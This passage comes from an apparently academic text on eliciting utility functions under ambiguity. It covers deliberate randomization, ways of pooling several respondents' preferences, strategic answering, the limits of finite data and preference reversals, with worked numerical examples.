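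In a portfolio problem, Chen and Liu prove that the portfolio with the highest expected utility under the fitted function is also optimal under two cautious criteria that account for response error. This robustness is limited. The model adds an error with the same distribution to every portfolio, so allowing for a bad draw lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The more cautious criterion also considers other utility functions, but only those that match the fitted one at every breakpoint, so it does not protect an investor whose answers produced the wrong values at those breakpoints.

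### When inconsistency is deliberate

All these repairs assume that the respondent has one stable preference and sometimes fails to report it. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this by repeating questions. Some repetitions were far apart, as in earlier experiments, while others came one after another, and participants knew in advance that the question would repeat. Forgetfulness or a change of mood could explain different answers to distant repetitions, but they are unlikely to explain different answers to the same question asked several times in a row.

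In Agranov and Ortoleva's study, most participants varied their answers to repeated questions, both when the repetitions were far apart and when they were announced and came in a row. The share was 71% for the repetitions in a row, and the people who varied their answers there also tended to do so when the repetitions were far apart. An earlier version of the study compares three explanations: tastes that change at random, mistakes, and deliberate randomization. People who randomize deliberately choose each option some of the time because they prefer a mixture to committing to either one.

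Expected utility theory rules out a strict preference for such a mixture. The expected utility of a coin toss between two prospects is the average of their expected utilities, so it can't exceed the higher one. But people who judge prospects by the worst of several utility functions, as in Maccheroni's model, can prefer the coin toss. Suppose someone uses one function with a = 0.5 and b = 0.7 and another with a = 0.4 and b = 0.8. The lower of the two expected utilities is 0.7 for both S and M. A coin toss between S and M has expected utilities of 0.725 and 0.75, so its value is 0.725, which gives this person a good reason to choose S on some occasions and M on others.

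Some people give contradictory answers because they want to randomize between the options. An analyst who treats these answers as errors will fit a single utility function to someone who does not have one. Agranov and Ortoleva relate the desire to randomize to incomplete preferences and to alternatives to expected utility.

The behaviour does not seem to be limited to near ties. In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva gave participants lists of choices in which one option stayed the same and the other gradually changed. In every row, participants could choose either option or randomize between them. Most randomized in most questions, over very wide ranges of values. They may have wanted to avoid committing, or found it hard to judge which option was better, so choosing to randomize does not by itself prove that someone values the mixture more than either option.

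The findings also raise doubts about the Gumbel model. With σ = 0.05, it predicts that someone would choose a 49% chance of 100 over a 50% chance of 100 about 45% of the time, because the expected utilities differ by only 0.01. Yet hardly anyone in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiments varied their answers when one option was clearly better. A model in which noise also depends on how easy the options are to compare would fit these results better.

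To check for deliberate randomization, an analyst can repeat a question immediately and tell the respondent that it is a repeat. A respondent who made a slip will probably correct it, while one who wants to randomize may keep switching. Allowing "toss a coin for me" as an answer is more direct. Suppose the respondent takes 50 for certain when the chance of 100 is below 60%, takes the gamble when it is above 70%, and asks for a coin toss in between. If the coin tosses reflect indecision, the range from 0.6 to 0.7 for b describes the respondent's own preference, and further questions about 50 will not narrow it.

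## Combining the answers of several respondents

The company that plans to invest in Europe has several senior managers, who may disagree. Wu and colleagues suggest giving all of them the questionnaire and then forming the most conservative estimate of the group's preferences. They only sketch this idea. Their tests on portfolios and capital allocation each simulate a single decision maker, so the tests don't show how the idea would work for a group.

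The suggestion also leaves open how to form the estimate. The analyst could keep only the functions that satisfy every manager's answers, which gives the intersection of the managers' ambiguity sets. Alternatively, the analyst could build a separate set for each manager and rate a prospect by the lowest value that any function in any of the sets gives it. This takes the worst case over the union of the sets, so the least satisfied manager determines the rating. Haskell and colleagues use the union when they propose that a group decision should use the utility function of its least favourable member.

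When another manager is added, the intersection shrinks or stays the same, so worst-case values never fall. Only the union becomes more cautious as more people answer, because it can only grow, which lowers worst-case values or leaves them unchanged.

### Two respondents who disagree

Suppose a second respondent answers both questions in the running example the other way, preferring a 70% chance of 100 to 50 for certain, and 25 for certain to a 50% chance of 100. With a = u(25) and b = u(50), these answers give b ≤ 0.7 and a ≥ 0.5. Together with concavity, they limit (a, b) to a triangle with corners (0.5, 0.667), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.55, 0.7). Every utility function in this triangle ranks M (an even chance of 25 or 100) above S (50 for certain), by between 0.05 and 0.083, whereas the first respondent's answers don't settle which of the two ranks higher.

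The two triangles touch at a single point, a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, so pooling the answers leaves one utility function. Under that function M is worth 0.75 and S is worth 0.7, so the analyst would recommend M with a maximum regret of zero. The four answers seem to measure the group's utility function exactly only because the respondents disagree. Had the second respondent preferred even a 69% chance of 100 to the 50, the pooled set would have been empty and the analyst would have noticed the conflict.

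With the wider class of quasi-concave choice functions, pooling can hide a conflict completely. In the earlier example, a respondent preferred (100, 0), an even chance of 0 or 100, to 25 for certain, which raised the worst-case value of (100, 0) from 0 to 25. Suppose a second respondent prefers the 25. Both answers hold if the two prospects are equally good, so the pooled set is not empty, and the worst-case value of (100, 0) stays at 25 despite the second answer. If the analyst instead takes the worst case over the two people, the value returns to 0.

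The table compares several ways of choosing between S and M for the two respondents. All of them use the same four answers.

| Rule | S | M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility under the one pooled function | 0.7 | 0.75 | M |
| Lower of the two worst-case utilities | 0.667 | 0.675 | M |
| Average of the two worst-case utilities | 0.683 | 0.713 | M |
| Larger of the two maximum regrets | 0.083 | 0.25 | S |
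| Lower of the two worst-case certainty equivalents | 50 | 37.5 | S |

The second row shows the conservative rule. The first respondent alone would get S, because their worst-case utility is 0.7 for S and 0.675 for M. The second respondent's worst-case utilities are 0.667 for S and 0.75 for M. The group picks M because its lowest worst-case utility across the two respondents is 0.675, slightly higher than 0.667 for S.

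### Whose preferences the answers describe

Pooling the managers' answers makes sense if they are all describing the same thing. A company may have one attitude to risk, set by its owners, which each manager knows only in part. Each answer is then evidence about the company's utility function, and if two answers contradict each other, the analyst can treat the contradiction like any other response error. If the managers are instead reporting their own preferences, contradictory answers can both be right, and no single utility function fits both.

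Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2011), in *Selection of a Representative Value Function for Robust Ordinal Regression*, suggest that the analyst can combine all the answers as if one person had given them when there are many options and each member is an expert on a small, separate group of them. If every member knows all the options, they suggest it is better to analyse each member's answers separately and then look for agreement and disagreement.

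The same choice between intersection and union arises when people disagree about probabilities. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) imagine the European Commission evaluating a climate policy. The French government thinks the probability of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. Suppose the Commission must prefer one policy to another whenever each government does so under every probability it considers plausible. Danan and colleagues prove that if the Commission gives weight to both governments, it can use only probabilities that both accept, here 40% to 50%.

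If the ranges do not overlap, the Commission can meet this requirement only by ignoring one of the governments. A government that is certain of one exact probability either gets no weight or imposes that probability on everyone. Danan and colleagues therefore also study a weaker requirement, which applies only to policies whose possible outcomes the governments value in the same way. The Commission may then use any weighted average of probabilities that at least one government accepts, here 10% to 60%. This weaker requirement can still be met if the French range is 10% to 30%.

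The case for the intersection is stronger for probabilities than for tastes. Two governments may have different evidence about the same climate, and combining it can bring both closer to the truth. But no such shared fact determines how much 50 is worth to two people with different tastes. In both of their results, Danan and colleagues combine the governments' tastes with a weighted sum of utilities, not with the intersection or the union.

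### Comparing utilities between people

Doubling the second respondent's utilities does not change the preferences they describe, but it raises that person's worst-case utilities to 1.333 for S and 1.5 for M. The lower of the two respondents' values is then 0.7 for S and 0.675 for M, so the conservative rule now picks S. Increasing the second respondent's scale by only 1.3% would be enough to reverse the choice.

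The rule therefore depends on a comparison that the questionnaire cannot provide. By setting u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1 for both people, the analyst assumes that going from 0 to 100 matters equally to each of them. That may be reasonable for two managers spending the company's money, but it is much less reasonable for a rich and a poor member of a cooperative who will receive the money themselves.

Changing the rule does not remove the problem. Minimax regret picks S in the table, but only until the second respondent's utilities are multiplied by three. Rescaling utilities does not change certainty equivalents, but comparing them across respondents assumes that a dollar is equally important to everyone.

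The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. In the form that Danan and colleagues gave in 2015, it has two assumptions. Every member and the group as a whole satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group considers one prospect at least as good as another whenever all its members do. The group's utility function must then be

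u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θ_I u_I + γ,

where u₁, …, u_I are the members' utility functions, the weights θ_i are not negative, and γ is a constant that does not affect any ranking.

The conservative rule conflicts with this result because it violates the independence axiom. Suppose the first respondent's true values are a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, and the second's are a = 0.55 and b = 0.7. S is then worth 0.8 to the first and 0.7 to the second, while M is worth 0.7 and 0.775. The lowest utility is 0.7 for both options, so the rule ranks them equally. But a coin toss between them is worth 0.75 to the first respondent and 0.7375 to the second, so the rule ranks the toss above both options. Independence requires the toss to rank equally with them, although one could defend ranking it higher because it gives both people a fair chance of getting what they want.

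Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. In the same example, equal weights favour S, with an average of 0.75 against 0.7375 for M. Doubling the second person's utilities, which is equivalent to giving that person twice the weight, makes M better. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a theorem of this kind cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has a meaning of its own.

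In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) add further conditions that determine the weights, including that the result must not depend on who holds which preference. They arrive at two rules that set each person's utility to 0 for their worst alternative and 1 for their best, then add up the utilities. One rule takes the worst and best from the alternatives currently available, and the other from all the alternatives that could ever arise.

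They illustrate the difference with an example adapted from David Pearce. Under policy x, four of five children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under policy y, the fifth child is cured and the other four get 1,000 toys each. If x and y are the only alternatives used to set the scale, each child's preferred policy has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, so x wins by four to one. If the scale also includes outcomes in which any of the other four dies, the extra toy makes almost no difference to their utilities and y wins.

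The first scale turns the decision into a vote when it is applied only to S and M. The convention in the running example corresponds to the second scale, provided that 0 and 100 are the worst and best possible outcomes for everyone. This gives the analyst a reason for the convention but does not show that the worst and best outcomes matter equally to different people. Peitler and Schlag also mention a rule by Yves Sprumont that uses the same scale but gives priority to the worst-off person. This rule is close to the conservative rule and, like it, drops the requirement that the group follow expected utility.

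### Weighted averages of worst cases

When the analyst knows each member only by an ambiguity set U_i, a natural version of Harsanyi's sum is

V(x) = θ₁ min over u in U₁ of E[u(x)] + … + θ_I min over u in U_I of E[u(x)].

The weighted sum of the members' worst-case values equals the worst case of the weighted sum, because the analyst can pick the least favourable function for each member separately. Using this sum lets everyone's answers affect the result, and large gains for some people can outweigh a small loss for another. Critics of averaging object to this trade-off because the person who loses may not be compensated.

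If the weights add up to 1 and the first respondent's weight is θ, S has a value of about 0.667 + 0.033θ and M has a value of 0.75 − 0.075θ. M is better when θ is below about 0.77. An analyst who can't justify exact weights can report this threshold. If everyone involved agrees that the first respondent's weight should be at most three quarters, M is better, and they don't need to agree on an exact weight.

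The analyst can also guard against the worst weights in a plausible range. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses such a method, which it attributes to Hu and Mehrotra, in studies of an outpatient clinic and an emergency department. The uncertain weights in those studies apply to competing objectives, but the idea also works for weights on people. If the analyst allows every possible set of weights, the worst set puts all the weight on the least satisfied member, which gives the conservative rule again.

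A milder form of caution uses the best case as well as the worst. Danan and colleagues (2016) describe rules that value an option at α times its lowest possible expected utility plus 1 − α times its highest, where α measures caution. They apply the formula to a group with uncertain beliefs, but it also works with the union of the two respondents' sets. The expected utility of S ranges from 0.667 to 1, and that of M from 0.675 to 0.775. M is better only if α is above 0.96, so a rule slightly less cautious than the conservative one would choose S.

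### When members are undecided

A member's set of utility functions may also describe someone who cannot rank some pairs of options. Danan and colleagues extended Harsanyi's theorem to this case in 2015. Under certain technical conditions, the group still respects unanimous preferences exactly when each of its utility functions is a weighted sum of utility functions, one from each member's set. The group can choose which functions to combine, and the weights can differ between combinations. It can even have a single utility function when every member is unable to rank some pairs.

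Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object that this gives the group too much freedom, because the group may discard a utility function that every member finds plausible. They add a second principle that if no member considers one prospect at least as good as another, the group should not either. They prove that, if all the members' functions agree on the ranking of at least one pair of outcomes, the group must then use every combination of the members' functions, each with some set of weights. The group therefore keeps any function that all the members share.

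Pooling the two respondents' answers violates this principle. An even chance of 25 or 50 is worth between 0.525 and 0.75 to the first respondent and between 0.583 and 0.625 to the second, while a 59% chance of 100 is worth 0.59 to both. Neither person's answers establish that the even chance is at least as good, but the single pooled function gives it 0.6 and ranks it higher.

The second principle may leave the group undecided about many pairs. It also becomes much more demanding when the probabilities are unclear. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that respecting reserved judgments can then require that one member's tastes determine the group's, even when all the members consider the same probabilities plausible.

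### Counting the members who agree

The analyst can avoid comparing utilities between people by asking how many members' answers support each conclusion. Slowinski, Mousseau and colleagues (2012) developed UTAGMS-GROUP for this purpose. It starts from each member's necessary preferences, which hold under all of that person's remaining functions, and possible preferences, which hold under at least one. The analyst then checks whether a preference of each kind holds for every member or only for some, which gives four results. The table applies them to S and M.

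| Preference | M at least as good as S | S at least as good as M |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for both respondents | No | No |
| Necessary for at least one | Yes | No |
| Possible for both | Yes | No |
| Possible for at least one | Yes | Yes |

Only M could be the better option for both respondents. Rescaling anyone's utilities cannot change this, because the analyst compares S and M only within one person's functions at a time. But the table does not show how large the possible losses are. S is better in 89% of the first respondent's triangle, and choosing M could lower that person's utility by up to 0.25. It would be sensible to ask the first respondent to choose between S and M before treating M as a consensus.

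As a group grows, fewer preferences are necessary for every member and more are necessary for at least one. The preferences that are necessary for every member are transitive, so the analyst can present them as a partial ranking. Those that are necessary for at least one member may not be transitive, because one member may necessarily prefer a to b and another b to c, while no member necessarily prefers a to c.

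*Preference elicitation for MCDA* (Mousseau, 2008) works through an example with three decision makers and 20 options rated on five criteria. Each person compares three pairs of options, and no two people compare the same pair. Their answers still conflict. The first person prefers option 1 to option 2, and the third prefers option 4 to option 3.

These answers are incompatible because of how the options are rated. Option 1 is one level higher than option 2 on both the first and fifth criteria, but three levels lower on the second. Option 3 has a larger advantage over option 4 on the first criterion, the same advantage on the fifth and a smaller disadvantage on the second. The method assumes that each criterion adds a separate amount to the total, and that this amount increases with the rating. Under that assumption, anyone who prefers option 1 to option 2 must also prefer option 3 to option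 4. The three people might never have discovered this conflict through discussion, because none of them had openly contradicted another.

Mousseau finds such conflicts by searching for the smallest sets of answers whose removal leaves at least one compatible function. In the example, removing either of the two conflicting answers is enough. Repeating the search for every subset of members shows which subsets could form a coalition with a common utility function. Ten members have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so this is practical for a committee but not for a large electorate. Mousseau warns that removing the fewest answers is not always best. A member may be very sure of the answer that the computer would remove.

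Despite their conflict, the three people agree on some pairs. Each person's answers imply that option 6 is better than option 7, although only the first person compared those two directly. An analyst who pooled the answers and found an empty set would have missed this agreement.

When a group needs a complete ranking, Kadziński and colleagues choose one compromise function. They aim for a wide gap between two options' scores when one option is necessarily better for all the members, and a narrow gap when the answers support neither. If the members' answers conflict, they aim for a larger gap when a preference holds for a whole coalition than when it holds for only part of it. Members can compare the function's scores with their own views more easily than they can examine a whole set of functions.

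This still gives everyone's agreement the same weight, whether they have a strong preference or hardly care. The method also requires all members to accept the same ratings of the options. If two managers disagree about how profitable an investment will be, they need to settle the disagreement, or represent it as uncertainty, before comparing their preferences.

### A distribution over utility functions

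Another approach uses the share of people who hold each preference. *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) develops the mathematics for one person whose preferences vary at random. Its example is Hannah, who cannot decide between two jackets. Jacket A has a utility of 0.9 for her in one mood and 0.4 in another, while jacket B always has a utility of 0.5. If the first mood occurs at least half the time, A has an average utility of at least 0.65 and is the better choice. If nothing is known about how often each mood occurs, the worst case for A is 0.4, so the cautious choice is B.

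An analyst could replace Hannah's moods with the members of a group. If at least half the members value A at 0.9 and the rest value it at 0.4, the average is again at least 0.65. Contradictory answers do not empty the set, because different members can have different functions. As with averaging over one person's possible functions, only the average function matters. The method therefore finds the best decision under the worst average function consistent with the data.

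This is especially useful when the analyst has questioned only a sample of the people affected. Hu and colleagues use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original one, to estimate how far the sample's average may be from the true average. In one illustration with 50 observations, the bootstrap gives a considerably smaller range than a standard theoretical bound. A housing agency that surveys 50 tenants could use it to allow for the tenants it did not ask.

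Hu and colleagues say that their model describes a single decision maker, and extending it to groups has two weaknesses. First, Hannah loses from a poor choice on some days and gains on others, whereas some members of a group may lose every day. Second, the method assumes that the analyst can observe each person's utility function by asking them to score outcomes. A few pairwise comparisons only narrow each person's utility function to a set of possible functions, so the analyst would have to choose one from each set or work with a range of averages.

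### Expert panels

In the ordinal priority approach, a decision maker who consults several experts first ranks them by importance. Each expert then independently ranks the criteria, and the options under each criterion. A linear program converts these rankings into weights for the experts, criteria and options. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* adds a worst-case utility function for each expert on each criterion and allows for errors in the rankings. It applies the method to choosing an emergency supplier during the 2021 rainstorm in Zhengzhou, China.

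Rankings are quick to collect, which is valuable in an emergency, and working independently discourages the experts from following the most senior person. But the program has to convert the rankings into numbers. In the original version, if every expert ranks all the criteria without ties, an expert's weight is proportional to 1 divided by their rank. With three experts, the top one therefore gets 55% of the total weight, the second 27% and the third 18%, even if the decision maker thinks they are almost equally good.

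This solves the problem of comparing people by giving someone the authority to decide who counts for more. That is easier to accept for experts advising on a shared goal than for people whose own interests are at stake. In the running example, ranking the first respondent above the second would give them weights of two thirds and one third. The average of worst cases would still favour M, since the choice changes only if the first respondent has a weight of at least 0.77.

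### How much power one member has

The most serious objection to the conservative rule is that one person can determine the outcome, even without having unusual preferences. Suppose a third manager joins the group but answers no questions. The analyst knows only that this manager is risk averse, so their worst-case utilities are 0.5 for S and 0.625 for M. No risk-averse person can have lower utilities, so these become the group's values, and the first two managers' answers no longer have any effect.

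The conservative rule therefore gives the most influence to the person the analyst knows least about. Pooling has the opposite fault of favoring the person the analyst knows most about. The second respondent's triangle is 27 times smaller than the first's, and a respondent who gave exact certainty equivalents could alone reduce the pooled set to a single function.

The analyst can limit the first problem by asking everyone enough questions to make their sets similar in size, and by leaving out people who do not respond. These steps do not help if a well-understood member has extreme preferences. Defenders of the rule can reply that its purpose is to protect such a person. In a partnership that any member can leave, a decision that one partner finds intolerable may end the partnership, so each partner can reasonably have something close to a veto. The argument is weaker for a public agency,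 where a small benefit for one person could block a large benefit for thousands.

### What happens as the group grows

The rule's choice also depends on the size of the group. Suppose the analyst knows each member's utility function exactly, and the functions are spread evenly over the initial triangle of increasing concave functions. Two thirds of such people prefer S to M. The conservative rule picks M for one third of single-member groups, but for about 44% of groups of two, 66% of groups of five and 84% of groups of ten. For very large groups it almost always picks M, although most members prefer S.

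This happens because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cares almost only about the average payoff. On the scale from 0 to 100, that person gives both S and M a lower utility than anyone else in the group does, so the group's values approach 0.5 for S and 0.625 for M. With worst-case certainty equivalents, the choice shifts in the opposite direction as the group grows. A large group will probably include someone who gains almost nothing from payoffs above 25. For that person, M is little better than 25 for certain, so the rule picks S.

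One reply is that a promise to protect everyone is harder to keep when there are more people to protect, but this does not justify a result that depends on how the analyst scales utility. Another possibility is to ignore the lowest few values. In the same population, a rule that uses the utility that 90% of members reach or exceed still picks M, but changing the threshold to 80% narrowly favors S. An average does not drift in this way as the group grows. In a large group drawn from this population, it is about 0.83 for S and 0.79 for M, and adding more people makes it more stable.

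### Strategic answers

Respondents who know how the analyst will use their answers may not answer honestly. Under the conservative rule, anyone who wants M can get it by pretending to care only about average payoffs. They choose the 70% chance of 100 over 50 for certain, and the 50% chance of 100 over 25 for certain. These two answers leave worst-case utilities of 0.5 for S and 0.625 for M, and the other members' answers cannot change the group's choice.

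A member who wants S has no such strategy. In the two-person example, the second respondent keeps the group's value for S at 0.667 or below. The first respondent would have to push M's value below that, but every concave function that gives M less than 0.667 gives S even less. Using certainty equivalents reverses the advantage. Someone who always chooses the sure amount can then lower M's value to 25 and secure S, while someone who wants M cannot secure it by exaggerating.

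Exaggeration has less effect on a weighted average. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, a concave function can put S above M by at most 0.25, and M above S by at most 0.125. If all members have equal weight and exaggerate as much as possible, M wins only if it has more than twice as many supporters as S. Exaggeration can still change the result, to the advantage of S's supporters, but one person cannot overrule a large majority.

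The analyst can make strategic answers harder by using the questionnaire before anyone knows the options, or by not announcing how the answers will be combined. A company can often take the first precaution if it sets its attitude to risk once and then applies it to many investments. Keeping the method secret is less attractive, because members may reasonably refuse to accept a decision if they cannot see how it was made. Secrecy may also fail, since members can easily guess that "always take the gamble" is a useful strategy. A long run of such answers might alert the analyst, but an honest member who cares only about the average payoff would answer in the same way.

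In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under any voting rule where at least three options can win, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless the rule is a dictatorship. With only two options, a simple majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. A group could therefore use the questionnaire to reduce a long list of options to two, and then vote between them. Members could still try to influence which two options reach the vote, and the vote doesn't account for how strongly people feel.

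## What the questionnaire cannot show, and how to check the result

Even if a respondent reads every question carefully and answers honestly, several utility functions will still fit the answers, and all of them may belong to the wrong class. The answers may also depend on the wording of the questions, or describe a preference that the respondent formed during the interview and will not keep.

### How far finitely many answers go

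Suppose a respondent strictly prefers the option they choose in every question, and their utility function would still satisfy the analyst's assumptions if their utilities changed slightly. A small enough change then leaves all the answers the same, so functions close to the true one fit the answers equally well. More questions can shrink this group of functions but can't reduce it to one.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, studied whether the group at least shrinks toward the truth. They imagine an experimenter, Alice, who asks Bob to choose between two options, over and over. Apart from a technical condition on the options themselves, they need three assumptions:

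- The questions are exhaustive. Alice's options come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she eventually asks Bob to compare every pair of options she uses.
- Preferences are locally strict. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options very close to x and y for which the first is strictly better. This rules out whole regions of indifference.
- The class of preferences is closed. If a sequence of preferences in the class approaches a limit, the limit is also in the class.

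If Bob's true preference is in the class and he makes no mistakes, then any sequence of preferences from the class that fit his answers converges to his true preference.

Chambers and colleagues show why the last assumption matters. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1, let Bob prefer larger numbers, and suppose Alice never asks about exactly 0. Consider a rival preference that ranks 0 as high as 1, falls steeply to its lowest point at 1/k, and rises from there. If k is large enough, the lowest point is below every number Alice has used, so the rival fits all of Bob's answers. As k grows, the rivals approach a preference that treats 0 as equally good as everything else, and Alice never discovers the error. Assuming that more is better rules out all these rivals.

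For a fixed list of prizes, expected utility preferences meet the conditions once the analyst excludes the preference that is indifferent among all lotteries. An endless supply of varied questions would therefore determine a = u(25) and b = u(50) in the running example. Chambers and colleagues also allow for mistakes in Bob's answers. Alice then picks the preference that contradicts the fewest answers, which she can do without knowing how often Bob errs. This estimate converges to his true preference if her questions are random and he is always more likely to choose the option he prefers than the other one.

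Their bound on the number of questions is much less encouraging. Suppose the chance of a mistake stays below one half by some fixed margin. With d prizes, the number of random questions that is certain to be enough is at most proportional to

(1/η)^(8(d − 1)),

where η is the permitted error in the utilities. With four amounts of money the exponent is 24, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by almost 17 million. With five amounts it multiplies the bound by more than four billion. The true requirement may be far lower, especially if the analyst chooses the questions well, so the formula is no guide to how long a questionnaire should be. But it shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken as the number of unknown utilities grows.

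More attributes also require more questions. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study utility functions that are weighted sums of attributes. If the questions are random and the answers contain no mistakes, the number of questions sufficient to predict the answers to further questions of the same kind grows in proportion to the number of attributes. Recovering the weights is harder, and Ge and colleagues prove that for many distributions of questions it can't be done efficiently, even from perfect answers.

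Suppose every question offers two phones, one of which is cheaper and has a longer battery life. Any positive weights on low price and battery life predict all the answers correctly, so the analyst learns nothing about the weights from them. An analyst who can choose the questions avoids this problem, and Ge and colleagues prove that the weights can then be learned efficiently, with or without mistakes in the answers.

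Recovering a preference also doesn't automatically recover a utility function. Dividing all of someone's utilities by 10, then by 100, then by 1,000 leaves the preference unchanged, but the functions approach one that is zero everywhere. Normalizing the utilities prevents this, but *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) warns that a utility function can be unique and still not be recoverable from finite data. The paper also shows that when options pay money depending on the scenario, and more money in every scenario is better, a questionnaire that recovers the preference also recovers the utility function for many popular models, along with measures of risk aversion.

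### When the true function is outside the class

These guarantees assume that the true preference belongs to the class the analyst is searching. If it doesn't, they can fail. For example, the person with a debt of about 50 (a = 0.3 and b = 0.75) gives the same two answers as the respondent but lies outside the triangle.

Suppose the analyst uses the centre of the triangle, a = 0.45 and b = 0.8, to predict this person's choices in new questions. Each question offers either 25 or 50 for certain against a chance of winning 100, with the chance drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. The predictions about 25 fail only when the chance is between 30% and 45%, and those about 50 only when it is between 75% and 80%. If half the questions are about each amount, 90% of the predictions are correct, which would satisfy most analysts.

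But this person prefers an even chance of 50 or nothing to 25 for certain, and no function in the triangle represents that preference. For that decision, the analyst would recommend the 25 and report a maximum regret of zero. The class of functions was wrong, and the earlier questions were poorly suited to reveal the error.

Average accuracy on held-out questions, those whose answers the analyst did not use to build the set of remaining functions, can be misleading. Looking separately at the questions on which all the remaining functions agree is more informative. A single answer that contradicts their shared prediction may be a slip, but repeated contradictions in the same direction probably mean that the class of functions considered is too narrow.

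The assumption of expected utility creates a similar risk on a larger scale. Chambers and colleagues point out that, under expected utility, a person's choices within a small region of lotteries determine their preferences over all lotteries. An analyst could therefore ask only about gambles with a high chance of winning and extrapolate to those with a low chance. But someone who makes the Allais choices may look consistent with expected utility within such a region and depart from it elsewhere. Held-out questions should therefore resemble the decision, even if the other questions do not.

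### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

A held-out question in the same format can't reveal an effect of the format itself. The best-known example comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), which paired bets with about the same average payoff. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play in each pair, and later priced every bet separately.

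In the first experiment, 173 students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about an hour after choosing. None of them played the bets. Of these students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. In the second experiment, participants stated the highest price they would pay, which reduced the temptation to overprice long shots. In the third, 14 students played the bets for money, after long instructions and practice. The table gives the share of choices that the later prices contradicted.

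| Experiment | Price | Stakes | After choosing the safe bet | After choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Ordinary mistakes can't explain these figures. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which people have one true preference but make mistakes at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. No combination of rates fitted the results of any of the three experiments. Participants in the first experiment also reported preferences that were as strong for the choices they later contradicted as for the others.

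Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people put a price on an attractive bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward, usually too little. Choosing has no such starting point. The second experiment supports this account. A larger prize in the long shot raised its price relative to the safe bet but had almost no effect on choices, while the possible losses affected choices but not prices. Their later paper, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reports similar reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

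In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics. They paid some students a fixed amount and others according to one of their decisions, drawn at random. Students could also answer that they didn't care which bet they got, but almost nobody gave that answer. When students chose the safe bet, those with a fixed payment priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, and those paid by their decisions did so 70% of the time.

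Later work gives more support to the idea of stable preferences. In Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), participants priced bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds their bids generally matched their choices. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz's *Preference Reversals* re-examines existing data and finds that incentives matter. The total number of reversals changes little, but when participants have an incentive to tell the truth, a model of stable preferences with random errors fits the data as well as any model could. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz's *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (2012) reports an effect of playing the gambles out rather than only imagining them. In Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, participants watched the lotteries before deciding, which made the usual reversal less common, though still more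 common than the opposite one.

A questionnaire resembles the first experiments on preference reversals more than the later ones. Respondents usually see each question once, without markets or feedback, and rarely play the gambles. Experience can reduce reversals, but an analyst has little reason to rely on this effect when respondents have no such experience.

In the running example, the respondent's two answers put a between 0.35 and 0.5, so every function left in the ambiguity set values a 25% chance of 100 at less than 18 for certain. If the respondent then reverses that preference by refusing to sell the chance for less than 30, a can't exceed 0.25, and no concave function fits both the choices and the price. Asking only for choices would not have revealed this conflict.

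### Preferences formed during the interview

One explanation for such conflicts is that the respondent has a stable preference, which each format distorts differently. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) favour this kind of account in *Preference Reversals*. They found that people take longer over choices they later reverse, and they explain the pattern by imprecise preferences combined with overpricing of long shots. If this is right, slow answers are a warning sign, and an analyst who knew the size of the distortion could correct for it.

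On another view, people construct many of their preferences when asked, based on whatever the question makes prominent. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants explained that the value of a bet changed when it "wasn't being compared with something." Such a person may have no true utility function for the questionnaire to find. If so, the final ambiguity set describes how they respond to one kind of question.

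Consistent answers do not show that a person already had the preference before being asked, because people may work out an answer to the first question and then apply the same reasoning to the rest. Convergence does not show this either. The theorem of Chambers and colleagues applies to any pattern of answers that the class can fit, whatever produced it, so someone who adopted an arbitrary rule at the start and always followed it would lead Alice to a single, precise preference.

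A stronger possibility is that each choice changes the next one, because people come to like what they have chosen. Psychologists have reported such effects, but mostly with hypothetical choices and goods other than money. *Does choice change preferences?* tested for the effect using monetary lotteries with real payments and found no support for it. That reduces one worry about long questionnaires over money, though it doesn't show that people had the preferences before they answered.

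The two accounts agree that asking for choices is a better guide than asking for prices when the decision is a choice among portfolios. An analyst who advises on how much to pay for insurance has more reason to ask for prices.

### Letting the respondent decline to answer

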